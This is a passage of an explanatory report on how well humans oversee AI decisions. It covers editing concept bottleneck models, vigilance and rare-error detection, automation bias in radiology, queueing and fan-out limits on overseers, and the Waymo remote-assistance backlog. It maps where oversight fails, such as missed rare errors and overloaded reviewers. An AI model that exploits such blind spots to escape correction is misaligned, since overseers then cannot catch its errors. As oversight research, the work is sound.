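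Most people gave reasonably accurate probabilities overall, although a few people were far off. Easy cases raised the overall accuracy, because almost everyone correctly gave 0% to rare values such as purple. On average, people overestimated the probability of likely values and underestimated that of unlikely ones. Collins and colleagues think some people rounded "very likely" up to 100%, or saved effort by ignoring values that were possible but unlikely.

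The researchers then entered these answers into concept-based models. Some answers corrected the model's prediction of the species, while others made a correct prediction wrong. Training the models on uncertain labels reduced the damage but did not remove it, and in simulations, too much uncertainty in those labels made models worse. The participants never saw the model's values, and a program decided which of their answers to enter. The study therefore tested how models respond to realistic human answers, not how well people choose what to edit.

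Simpler ways of expressing doubt create a different problem, because software has to turn words into numbers and the choice of numbers can change the decision. The people who labelled the original bird dataset could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". In the toy knee model from the start of this report, suppose a radiologist marks both a narrow joint and a spur as "probably present" and rules out calcification. If the software converts "probably" to 0.7, the score is −3 + 2(0.7) + 2(0.7) = −0.2 and the probability of severe disease is 0.45. If it uses 0.8 instead, the score is 0.2 and the probability is 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model grades the disease as severe only in the second case.

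Collins and colleagues found that this choice of number could dramatically affect accuracy in the bird task. How the software spread the doubt also mattered. Models did worse when it assumed doubt about every option, whereas someone who hesitates between a dagger-like and a pointed beak may be quite sure that the beak is not rounded. Some later models learn when to rely on a person's answer and when to use their own prediction.

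### How many concepts people will check

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts because earlier research had found that long lists overwhelm people. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), 125 crowdworkers each looked at ten photographs, and most had to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present.

| Concepts listed | Median time per image | Time per concept | Share of present concepts recognised |
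|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 2.2 s | 71.7% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 1.7 s | 61.0% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 1.4 s | 56.8% |

With longer lists, people spent more time on each image but less on each concept, and they missed more of the concepts that were present. At the fastest of these speeds, checking the 112 attributes of the bird dataset would take them more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

Participants' mistakes often changed the result. A simple formula combined the concept values into a score for each of four possible classes. For every image used, the true values would lead the formula to the same class as the model. The participants' values led it to that class only about 64% of the time, regardless of how long the list of concepts was. So people who replaced every value in such a list with their own judgement could easily make the output worse.

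When participants chose the length of the list, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% picked 64, although longer lists explained more of the model's predictions. The study recommends fewer than 32 concepts, and many of the models in earlier sections have far more.

The crowdworkers filled in each list from scratch, whereas an editor starts with the model's values. Checking a value is probably quicker than supplying one, but people may accept a value they would not have chosen themselves. Software can shorten the task by initially showing only a few concepts, as Furby and colleagues did by putting the rest further down a scrollable list. Errors in the concepts further down are then harder to find.

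### Editing a profile of oneself

Some of the more encouraging results come from recommendation systems. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. It infers a user's interests from past activity and lists some of them in plain words. Users can edit this list, for example by removing "Reality TV" and adding "Painting". The system stores these edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority, so it does not quietly restore an interest that the user has removed.

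In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the listed interests as accurate. The researchers also tested whether adding an interest changed what people saw, by randomly assigning users to versions of the system in which the components that act on an added interest had been removed one after another. Same-day delivery of matching videos fell by 8.7 percentage points without extra weight in the ranking, by 11.1 without reserved places near the top, and by 13.7 without a dedicated search for matching videos. The search matters because the system can't rank matching videos higher if it hasn't found any.

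Smaller studies also suggest that such edits improve results. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender, inspired by CBMs, whose suggestions became 20% to 47% more accurate after users edited their profiles. In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), two computer scientists improved search results for 45 queries by editing the profiles behind them, but the profiles did not describe their own interests. Other tests involve no people, such as the one in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), where a language model wrote all the profile edits.

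Editing is unusually easy in these systems because users know their own interests best. Someone who says she likes painting is very unlikely to be wrong, and she sees the consequences every day and can change her mind. A radiologist who deletes a bone spur from a model's findings, by contrast, could be mistaken about the X-ray and might never find out.

### From helping users to overseeing a model

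All these studies gave participants each case, or their own profile, to review, so the results cannot show whether an overseer would have opened the right cases. The studies of clinicians, emails and sparrows also used models that were wrong in two or three of every ten cases, and participants judged only ten items. Bogani and colleagues also warned people in the supported groups that blindly trusting the model could lower their accuracy. An overseer of a good system sees errors much less often and has to keep looking for them over weeks or years.

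Some studies of AI assistance measure how well AI helps people correct their own mistakes, whereas an overseer needs to correct the AI's. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis and then saw an AI system's advice. Individual physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses, although they sometimes gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

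The sparrow study gives a rough idea of how its results might carry over to oversight. People with editable concepts gave the right answer for 60% of the birds that the model got wrong and 89% of those it got right. If their answer replaces the model's, they fix 60% of its errors (F = 0.60) and spoil 11% of its correct decisions (D = 0.11). The model was wrong about 20% of the birds, so the net-benefit formula from the first section gives

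0.20 × 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.11 = 0.032

or about three percentage points more than the model alone. With the same rates and a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, the result is

0.05 × 0.60 − 0.95 × 0.11 = −0.075

so their decisions would be 7.5 points less accurate than the model's. The break-even point is an error rate of about 15%.

People without any support seem to have been right on roughly 69% of the birds that the model got wrong, judging from the overall averages, while people with editable concepts were right on 60%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would fit automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking.

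F and D would probably change with a better model. People who learned that it was usually right would overrule it less often, which would protect more of its correct decisions but probably also let more of its errors through.

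## How well overseers notice errors

Someone overseeing a reliable system has to keep checking for errors that are almost never there, which is a different task from working out the answer to a case.

Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1940s, mostly with simulated radar displays, medical images and automated advice. None of the experiments below involved concept editing, so their results apply to it only by analogy, and some analogies are closer than others.

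### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more and more signals as their flights wore on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, notes that they were extensively trained and obviously motivated. The psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the problem in the laboratory with a pointer that moved one step round a blank dial every second. Participants had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred movements.

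Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same kind of decline, known as the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. A half-hour break restored their performance completely. Warning them that an aircraft was about to enter a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, had no effect. A telephone message urging them to try harder sharply improved detection, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, credit the interruption rather than the encouragement. The call provided both, so this condition alone cannot show which was responsible.

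Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. People may get worse at telling signals from everything else, become more reluctant to report signals they are unsure of, or stop looking for a while. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that the ability to distinguish signals usually fell. Critics reply that people raise almost no false alarms in easy tasks, so when they become more reluctant to report, their detections fall but their false alarms have little room to fall. The critics say the standard formulas then show a loss of ability that didn't happen. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies dismissing every such finding.

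The classic vigilance decrement may not apply well to concept editing. A skip of Mackworth's pointer lasted a second, but a wrong concept value stays on the screen until the overseer closes the case. Klein and Feltmate cite a 1971 book in which Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. The decrement should therefore be a greater concern for overseers who monitor a live feed of decisions than for those who open cases at their own pace.

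### Rare errors

A second effect is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. This is harder to avoid, because it also occurs with still images. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

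Signal detection theory separates ability from reluctance. Let h be the share of wrong decisions that an overseer flags and a the share of right ones that she flags by mistake. Then

sensitivity = z(h) − z(a)

criterion = −½ [z(h) + z(a)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose one overseer flags 84% of wrong decisions and 16% of right ones, while another flags 58% and 4%. Both have a sensitivity of 2. They are equally good at telling wrong from right, but the second has a criterion of 0.8 instead of 0 and demands more evidence before she speaks up.

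*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, so they were more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. Experts and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

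This reluctance is sometimes justified. If 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, the cautious overseer in the example catches about six errors and challenges about 40 correct decisions, while the other catches about eight errors and challenges about 158 correct decisions. If every challenge led to an edit, the cautious overseer would leave the system more accurate than the other would. Reluctance does harm when a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as with a missed cancer.

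Some of the apparent reluctance may be inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on sets of images in which either 10% or 50% contained a target. As their title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A person whose mind wanders and who keeps answering "absent" lowers both h and a, which looks like a stricter criterion.

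Feedback has opposite effects in vigilance and search research. Klein and Feltmate list it among the factors that reduce the vigilance decrement. In the search studies, immediate feedback on every image was associated with a shift almost one standard deviation larger than with no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "absent" answers teaches people to expect no target. An overseer who learns after each case that the system was right could similarly come to expect no errors.

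### Wrong advice from a machine

Unlike Mackworth's dial, an AI system suggests an answer, and automation bias can lead people to accept it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

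| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. None of the radiologists rated the images without suggestions, so the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The 12 cases with wrong suggestions may also have been harder.

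In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI had missed 14 cancers. On these, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

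The AI had also marked suspicious areas in 14 cases without cancer. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, compared with 21% without it. They seem to have dismissed false marks fairly easily but been misled when there was no mark. However, both changes would also occur if the readers had become less willing to call women back in the second round, which the study can't rule out because everyone did the unaided round first.

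If the pattern holds for concept lists, an overseer will find a false "spur present" more easily than a spur the model failed to list. She can check a false entry by looking for that spur in the X-ray, but to find an unlisted one, she has to search the image as she would without the list.

Warnings and training do not reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays after learning that the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

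People also make the reverse mistake of overriding correct advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that this becomes the bigger problem as systems improve, partly because people feel they should contribute something. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an old model now, and overruling a stronger one could reduce accuracy even more.

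Automation bias doesn't necessarily cancel the benefits of AI. Sánchez also reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with two human readers. It cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. This is strong evidence that AI can improve a screening programme, but the results don't show how often readers did an overseer's job of catching the AI's errors.

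### Losing skill and losing track

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the unusual cases that demand the most skill. Operators who only monitor a process also lose track of its current state, so they need time to work out what is happening before they can step in.

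Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with navigation decisions. An expert system did more of the choosing for some groups than for others, then failed, leaving people to decide alone. The more the system had chosen for them, the less they knew about the situation and the worse they performed after it failed. Both measures had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the degree of automation, where −1 would mean that the measure fell with every increase in automation.

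Skill can also fade over months. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients, and Sánchez treats the finding as a signal rather than proof.

A radiologist who edits a model's list of findings at least stays in practice at checking them. But she gets less practice at writing the list herself, which is the skill she needs when the encoder fails badly.

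### What a concept bottleneck model automates

Human-factors researchers often divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. In a concept bottleneck model, the encoder g automates analysis and the label predictor f automates the choice. The boundary between analysis and choice is clearer in a model that approves payments than in one that grades knee disease, because a severity grade is arguably just another finding until somebody acts on it.

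Where this boundary falls may matter a lot. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated. More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of +0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice, the correlations were +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down.

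That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The results listed for each experiment imply that only two of the six measured how people coped after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In these tests the automation stopped working, which people could hardly miss, whereas a CBM that makes a mistake keeps producing plausible answers.

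*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* distinguishes an alarm that only identifies a critical situation from one that also advises how to respond. A concept bottleneck model that shows its concepts next to its decision is like the second alarm, so showing the concepts does not by itself keep a person at the analysis stage. A developer could make the model like the first alarm by hiding its decision until the overseer has made her own, but this would lose some of the benefit of an automated decision when the system is right.

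The list's usefulness also depends on which part of the model has failed. If f is wrong but the findings are right, an expert may notice, without opening the X-ray, that the grade doesn't fit the findings. If g is wrong, f computes its decision from the wrong findings, so the list and the decision agree. In the toy knee model, a false spur and a narrow joint lead to "severe", which would seem reasonable to a reader. She could find the mistake only by checking the X-ray, and a tidy list of reasons may make her less likely to do so.

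Explanations sometimes help people resist a wrong answer. In the email study, people who saw concepts as well as the model's label rejected more of its mistakes than people who saw only the label. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports a study of heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms for Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, who had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered ratings (65 of 180) when the AI's rating appeared first, and 17.8% with heatmaps.

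The heatmap session always came last, so some of the improvement may be due to familiarity with the images. The researchers also altered the ratings, apparently without changing the heatmaps to match, so a radiologist could spot a rating that didn't fit the highlighted areas. Someone overseeing a CBM with a faulty encoder has no such mismatch to notice.

Extra output also takes time to read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that readers in the NHS study spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

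### What the remedies achieve and cost

A common proposal is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Pesapane and colleagues did this with half of the altered ratings. The radiologists still changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases (61 of 180), barely less than the 36.1% in which they followed the AI when its rating came first. The real difference may be even smaller, because a radiologist whose first reading was already wrong could not be counted as misled. If 86% of the first readings were right, the same as the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases, they changed about 39% of their right answers to the AI's wrong ones.

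Some changes of mind are improvements. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output. Their reasons for changing a rating were split about equally among three categories: the output drew their attention to something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI more than themselves, or the reason was different or unclear. Recording a first judgement at least shows how often people change their minds after seeing the AI's output. But it requires somebody to work through every case in full, which uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

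Inserting known errors directly addresses the problem of rarity. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, which was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

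Raising the error rate can take many planted errors. If 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, software has to add 100 known errors to bring the rate up to 10%, which increases the overseer's workload by a tenth. Bringing it up to 50% takes 980 known errors and nearly doubles the workload. Filtering out easy cases would still leave errors rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's estimate that removing half of all screening cases would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

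Planted errors also provide a way to measure P(noticed | reviewed), the second factor in the share of wrong decisions that an overseer fixes. If she catches 70 of 100, her true rate is probably between 60% and 80%. Concept lists make planting easy, because software can flip a value and restore it after the review. But random flips may be easier to spot than the encoder's real mistakes, which tend to occur where the image is misleading. The measured rate would then be too high.

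Rotating staff is the best-supported remedy for fatigue, though the evidence concerns breaks rather than handovers. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after 30 minutes' rest. In another early experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. Those pauses take up about a tenth of the working time. Alternating half-hour shifts would need two people for every post, and the person taking over might not know what has just happened. Errors are also just as rare after a break, so a rested overseer can still expect every case to be fine.

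There is less evidence that showing a model's uncertainty helps overseers notice errors. In the RSNA article *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, but his team's experiment did not test this. In-Mind recommends labels such as "low" and "high" confidence, because people find percentages hard to use. Both ideas work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

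Marking the values a model is uncertain about helps overseers find some errors, but it also gives them a reason not to check the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 concept values are wrong, and the model marks 100 values as uncertain, including 30 of the errors. Since 30% of the marked values are wrong, checking them is worthwhile and keeps the overseer alert. The other 20 errors are spread among the 900 values that the model presents as certain, where only about one in 45 is wrong.

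## How many decisions one overseer can correct in time

Even a skilled overseer can catch errors only in the cases she opens, and an edit helps only if she finishes it before the decision takes effect. Both limits depend on how fast cases arrive and how long she spends on each one.

### One overseer and a queue

An overseer's utilisation is the share of her time that incoming cases take up. It equals the arrival rate (cases per hour) multiplied by the handling time (how long she spends on each case, including any edit). If 84 cases arrive per hour and each takes her 30 seconds on average, she is busy for 42 minutes of the hour, a utilisation of 70%.

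She has 18 minutes to spare, but queues still form, because cases sometimes arrive close together and some take longer than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for a simple version of this situation. Cases arrive at random and independently of each other, handling times also vary at random (most are short and a few are long), and one person takes the cases in order. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is then

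time in the system = handling time / (1 − utilisation)

A 30-second check takes 30 / 0.3 = 100 seconds at 70% utilisation and 30 / 0.05 = 600 seconds at 95%. The same model gives the chance that the overseer finishes a case within t seconds of its arrival:

P(in time) = 1 − e^(−t(1 − utilisation) / handling time)

The table applies both formulas to 30-second checks of decisions that take effect after five minutes.

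| Utilisation | Cases per hour | Average time in the system | Share finished in time | Cases finished in time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 s | 99% | 60 |
| 70% | 84 | 100 s | 95% | 80 |
| 90% | 108 | 300 s | 63% | 68 |
| 95% | 114 | 600 s | 39% | 45 |

Raising the overseer's load from 84 to 114 cases an hour means she checks 35 fewer cases in time each hour, although she works harder. With these numbers, she checks the most cases in time at a utilisation of about 78%. If decisions took effect after an hour instead of five minutes, the best utilisation would be about 96%. The model assumes she doesn't skip cases whose deadline has passed. If she did, she could check more cases in time at high loads.

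If every check took exactly 30 seconds, the average time per case at 95% utilisation would be 315 seconds instead of 600. If cases came in bursts, it would be longer. When two overseers at 95% utilisation have separate queues, the average is 600 seconds per case, but when they share one queue, it falls to 308 because neither sits idle while the other has cases waiting. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) found a similar benefit when it compared separate teams of remote operators in three counties with one team for all three.

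At 100% utilisation or more, the formula no longer gives an answer. The queue keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers usually ask how many machines one person can manage, a number they call fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the standard formula. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to put it right:

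fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10. The formula applies equally to software that stops every nine minutes for human input.

However, Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that the ideal figure of ten assumes that requests come one at a time and get an immediate answer, that the operator is never idle while a machine needs her, and that she always turns to the right machine. If neglect and interaction times vary at random, ten of these robots keep her busy 83% of the time, and each robot waits an average of two minutes for one minute of help. The queue can't grow without limit here, because a waiting robot makes no new requests.

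Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. More robots make the choice harder, and more varied situations take longer to recall. In their experience, entering the command takes up little of the total when a person manages several robots. If the same holds for concept lists, a quick way to enter edits will save an overseer little time, because she still has to open each case and understand it.

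Neglect time also depends on how much users trust the robot. Olsen and Wood first estimated it by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck or reached a goal. These estimates were too high because users often redirected a robot before it ran into trouble, or gave it only short tasks, doubting it could manage longer ones.

### Four drones and the 70% rule

Cummings and Mitchell tested how far waiting reduces fan-out. Twelve people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Four versions of the software gave different amounts of help, from a plain table of times to a version that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

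The researchers measured three kinds of delay. After selecting a drone in trouble, operators took 82 seconds on average to send it a solution. A drone that needed help while the operator was busy with another one waited 35 seconds. The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, occurred when an idle operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. These delays made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds.

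Let WT be the time a machine spends waiting in the queue or unnoticed. The formula becomes

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

and a one-minute wait lowers the robot example from 10 to 5.5. In the experiment, including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%. Even the version that fired automatically lost 36%. A queue formula alone would have missed most of the problem, because it assumes that the operator knows which cases are waiting.

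One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users spent so much time improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and in the harder sessions their drones queued for significantly longer than those of people using the automatic version. An editing screen that recalculates the decision after every click might distract an overseer in a similar way. But only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

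Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies for a rule that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. In one experiment behind the rule, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and did markedly worse with 16. Testing only three workloads cannot show exactly where the decline begins. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested the same loads on 42 students and did not confirm earlier estimates of how many missiles a person can handle. Their study suggests that such limits vary with the people and the software, though it came out before the Navy results and so was not an attempt to repeat them.

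Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested 74 people and found, without relying on a single cut-off, that busier operators took longer to turn to vehicles that needed them. This delay adds to the time spent waiting in the queue, so the simple formula is probably too optimistic at high utilisation. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggests that teams of operators may do better below their maximum capacity.

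Very light workloads can also cause problems, because people with little to do may stop paying attention. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people who remotely guided automated vehicles past road works, found that participants were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one. Planning for about 70% is therefore reasonable when decisions have short deadlines, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as a fixed human limit.

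### Before, during or after the decision

An overseer has the best chance of preventing harm if she edits a decision before it takes effect. A system can hold each decision until she approves it, but this delays the right decisions as well as the wrong ones. Or it can give her a limited time to object before the decision takes effect. This limits the delay, but decisions she had no time to look at go through just like those she approved.

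The 30-second window in the drone experiment is very short for an overseer with a queue. In the simple model, an overseer with checks that average 30 seconds and 70% utilisation finishes only 26% of cases within 30 seconds of their arrival. Even with no queue, she would finish only 63% in that time, because some checks take longer than average.

Once a system has started to act, the overseer also needs time to find out what it has done so far. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, but they could not measure it separately, because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood a new problem. If reorientation adds ten seconds to each 30-second check, then at 84 cases an hour, utilisation rises from 70% to 93%, and the average time a case spends in the system rises from 100 seconds to 600. If an urgent case interrupts another check, she has to reorient herself for the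 urgent case and again when she returns to the one she left.

The situation can also change while the overseer works. A drone keeps flying during the 82 seconds needed to send it a new plan, so the plan may be out of date when it arrives. A system that pauses avoids this problem, but pausing can be harmful, as when a car stops in the middle of a junction.

Edits made after the decision have no such deadline, so the overseer can work through a backlog with little idle time. They can correct the decision only to the extent that somebody can still undo it. A company can pay a refund it wrongly refused last week, but a hospital can't reverse an unnecessary operation. A late edit can also reveal a recurring error and prevent the next case, which may be worth more than correcting the original decision.

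### Ten thousand decisions a day

An example using the five conditions from the first section shows how these limits combine. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 500 are wrong. An overseer checks 720 of them at random, which at 30 seconds each takes six hours of her eight-hour shift. She notices 33% of the errors she sees, the rate at which participants in the sparrow study changed wrong concepts. She enters the right value for 90% of the errors she notices, and 80% of those edits fix the decision. The last two figures are illustrative. Assume for now that she always acts in time.

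She reviews 7.2% of the decisions, so she sees 36 of the 500 wrong ones. The number she fixes is

500 × 0.072 × 0.33 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 1 = 8.6

or about nine a day, which is 1.7% of the errors. To check every decision, the organisation would need 14 overseers. Together they would fix 500 × 0.33 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 119 errors and leave 381. In both cases, each corrected decision costs about 42 minutes of checking.

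The next table changes one assumption at a time for the single overseer.

| Assumption | Errors fixed per day |
|---|---|
| As above | 8.6 |
| Every edit with the right value fixes the decision | 10.7 |
| She always enters the right value | 9.5 |
| She notices 66% of the errors she sees | 17.1 |
| Half the decisions take effect before she finishes | 4.3 |
| Only 50 decisions a day are wrong | 0.9 |

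Much of the research on concept bottleneck models tries to make edits more effective. In this example, perfectly effective edits would correct only two more decisions a day out of 500. Better detection could correct more, but it usually takes longer. If the overseer noticed 66% of errors by spending a minute on each case, she would check only 360 cases and still fix 8.6 errors. With enough staff to check every case, the slower checks would double the number of errors fixed, to 238, but would need 28 people instead of 14. If the system can identify cases that are more likely to be wrong, sending her those would let her fix more errors in the same time.

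The true figure could be higher or lower than 33%. Errors are rarer here than in the sparrow study, which would probably lower it, but professional training might raise it.

Deadlines further reduce the number of errors the overseer fixes. If the sampled decisions arrive at random and take effect after five minutes, an overseer at 75% utilisation reviews 92% of them in time and fixes 7.9 errors a day. Checking 912 cases a day would raise her utilisation to 95%, but she would review only 39% of them in time and fix 4.3 errors.

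These figures leave out the correct decisions that the overseer spoils. If she wrongly edits 5% of the 684 correct decisions among her 720 cases, and 80% of those edits change the decision, she spoils 27 decisions while fixing nine. To fix more decisions than she spoils, she has to wrongly edit fewer than about 1.6% of the correct ones. The clinicians who reviewed Color Health's cancer records stayed well below this limit, so professionals with good evidence can do it. With 14 overseers, fixes and mistakes grow in the same proportion, so extra staff would not solve the problem.

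### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and tested a real queue of this kind. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

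Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that traffic lights began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to its agents rose well above normal, and the agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops involved no dark signal and were caused by heavy traffic or other drivers, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers alone.

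*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city cautions that its staff were too busy with the emergency to record every problem, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

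Staffing figures help explain how such a backlog can form. Waymo (2026) reported on its website that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in mid-February, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to give the ratio, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. How often the cars request help is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry disclosed it.

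Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. With 43 cars per agent, an agent is busy 70% of the time if each car asks for help about once every 31 minutes, and all of the time if each asks about once every 21 minutes. So a rise of less than half in the rate of requests would use up all the spare capacity.

An overload also lasts longer than the surge that causes it. Suppose one agent can answer at most 120 requests an hour, and requests rise from 84 to 150 an hour. The queue then grows by 30 an hour. After 55 minutes, about 27 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 14 minutes to reach the front. If requests then fall back to 84 an hour, the agent needs another 46 minutes to clear the queue. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because waiting cars make no new requests. In San Francisco, reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A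 backlog would explain that, but so would ordinary congestion, or people taking time to report what they had seen.

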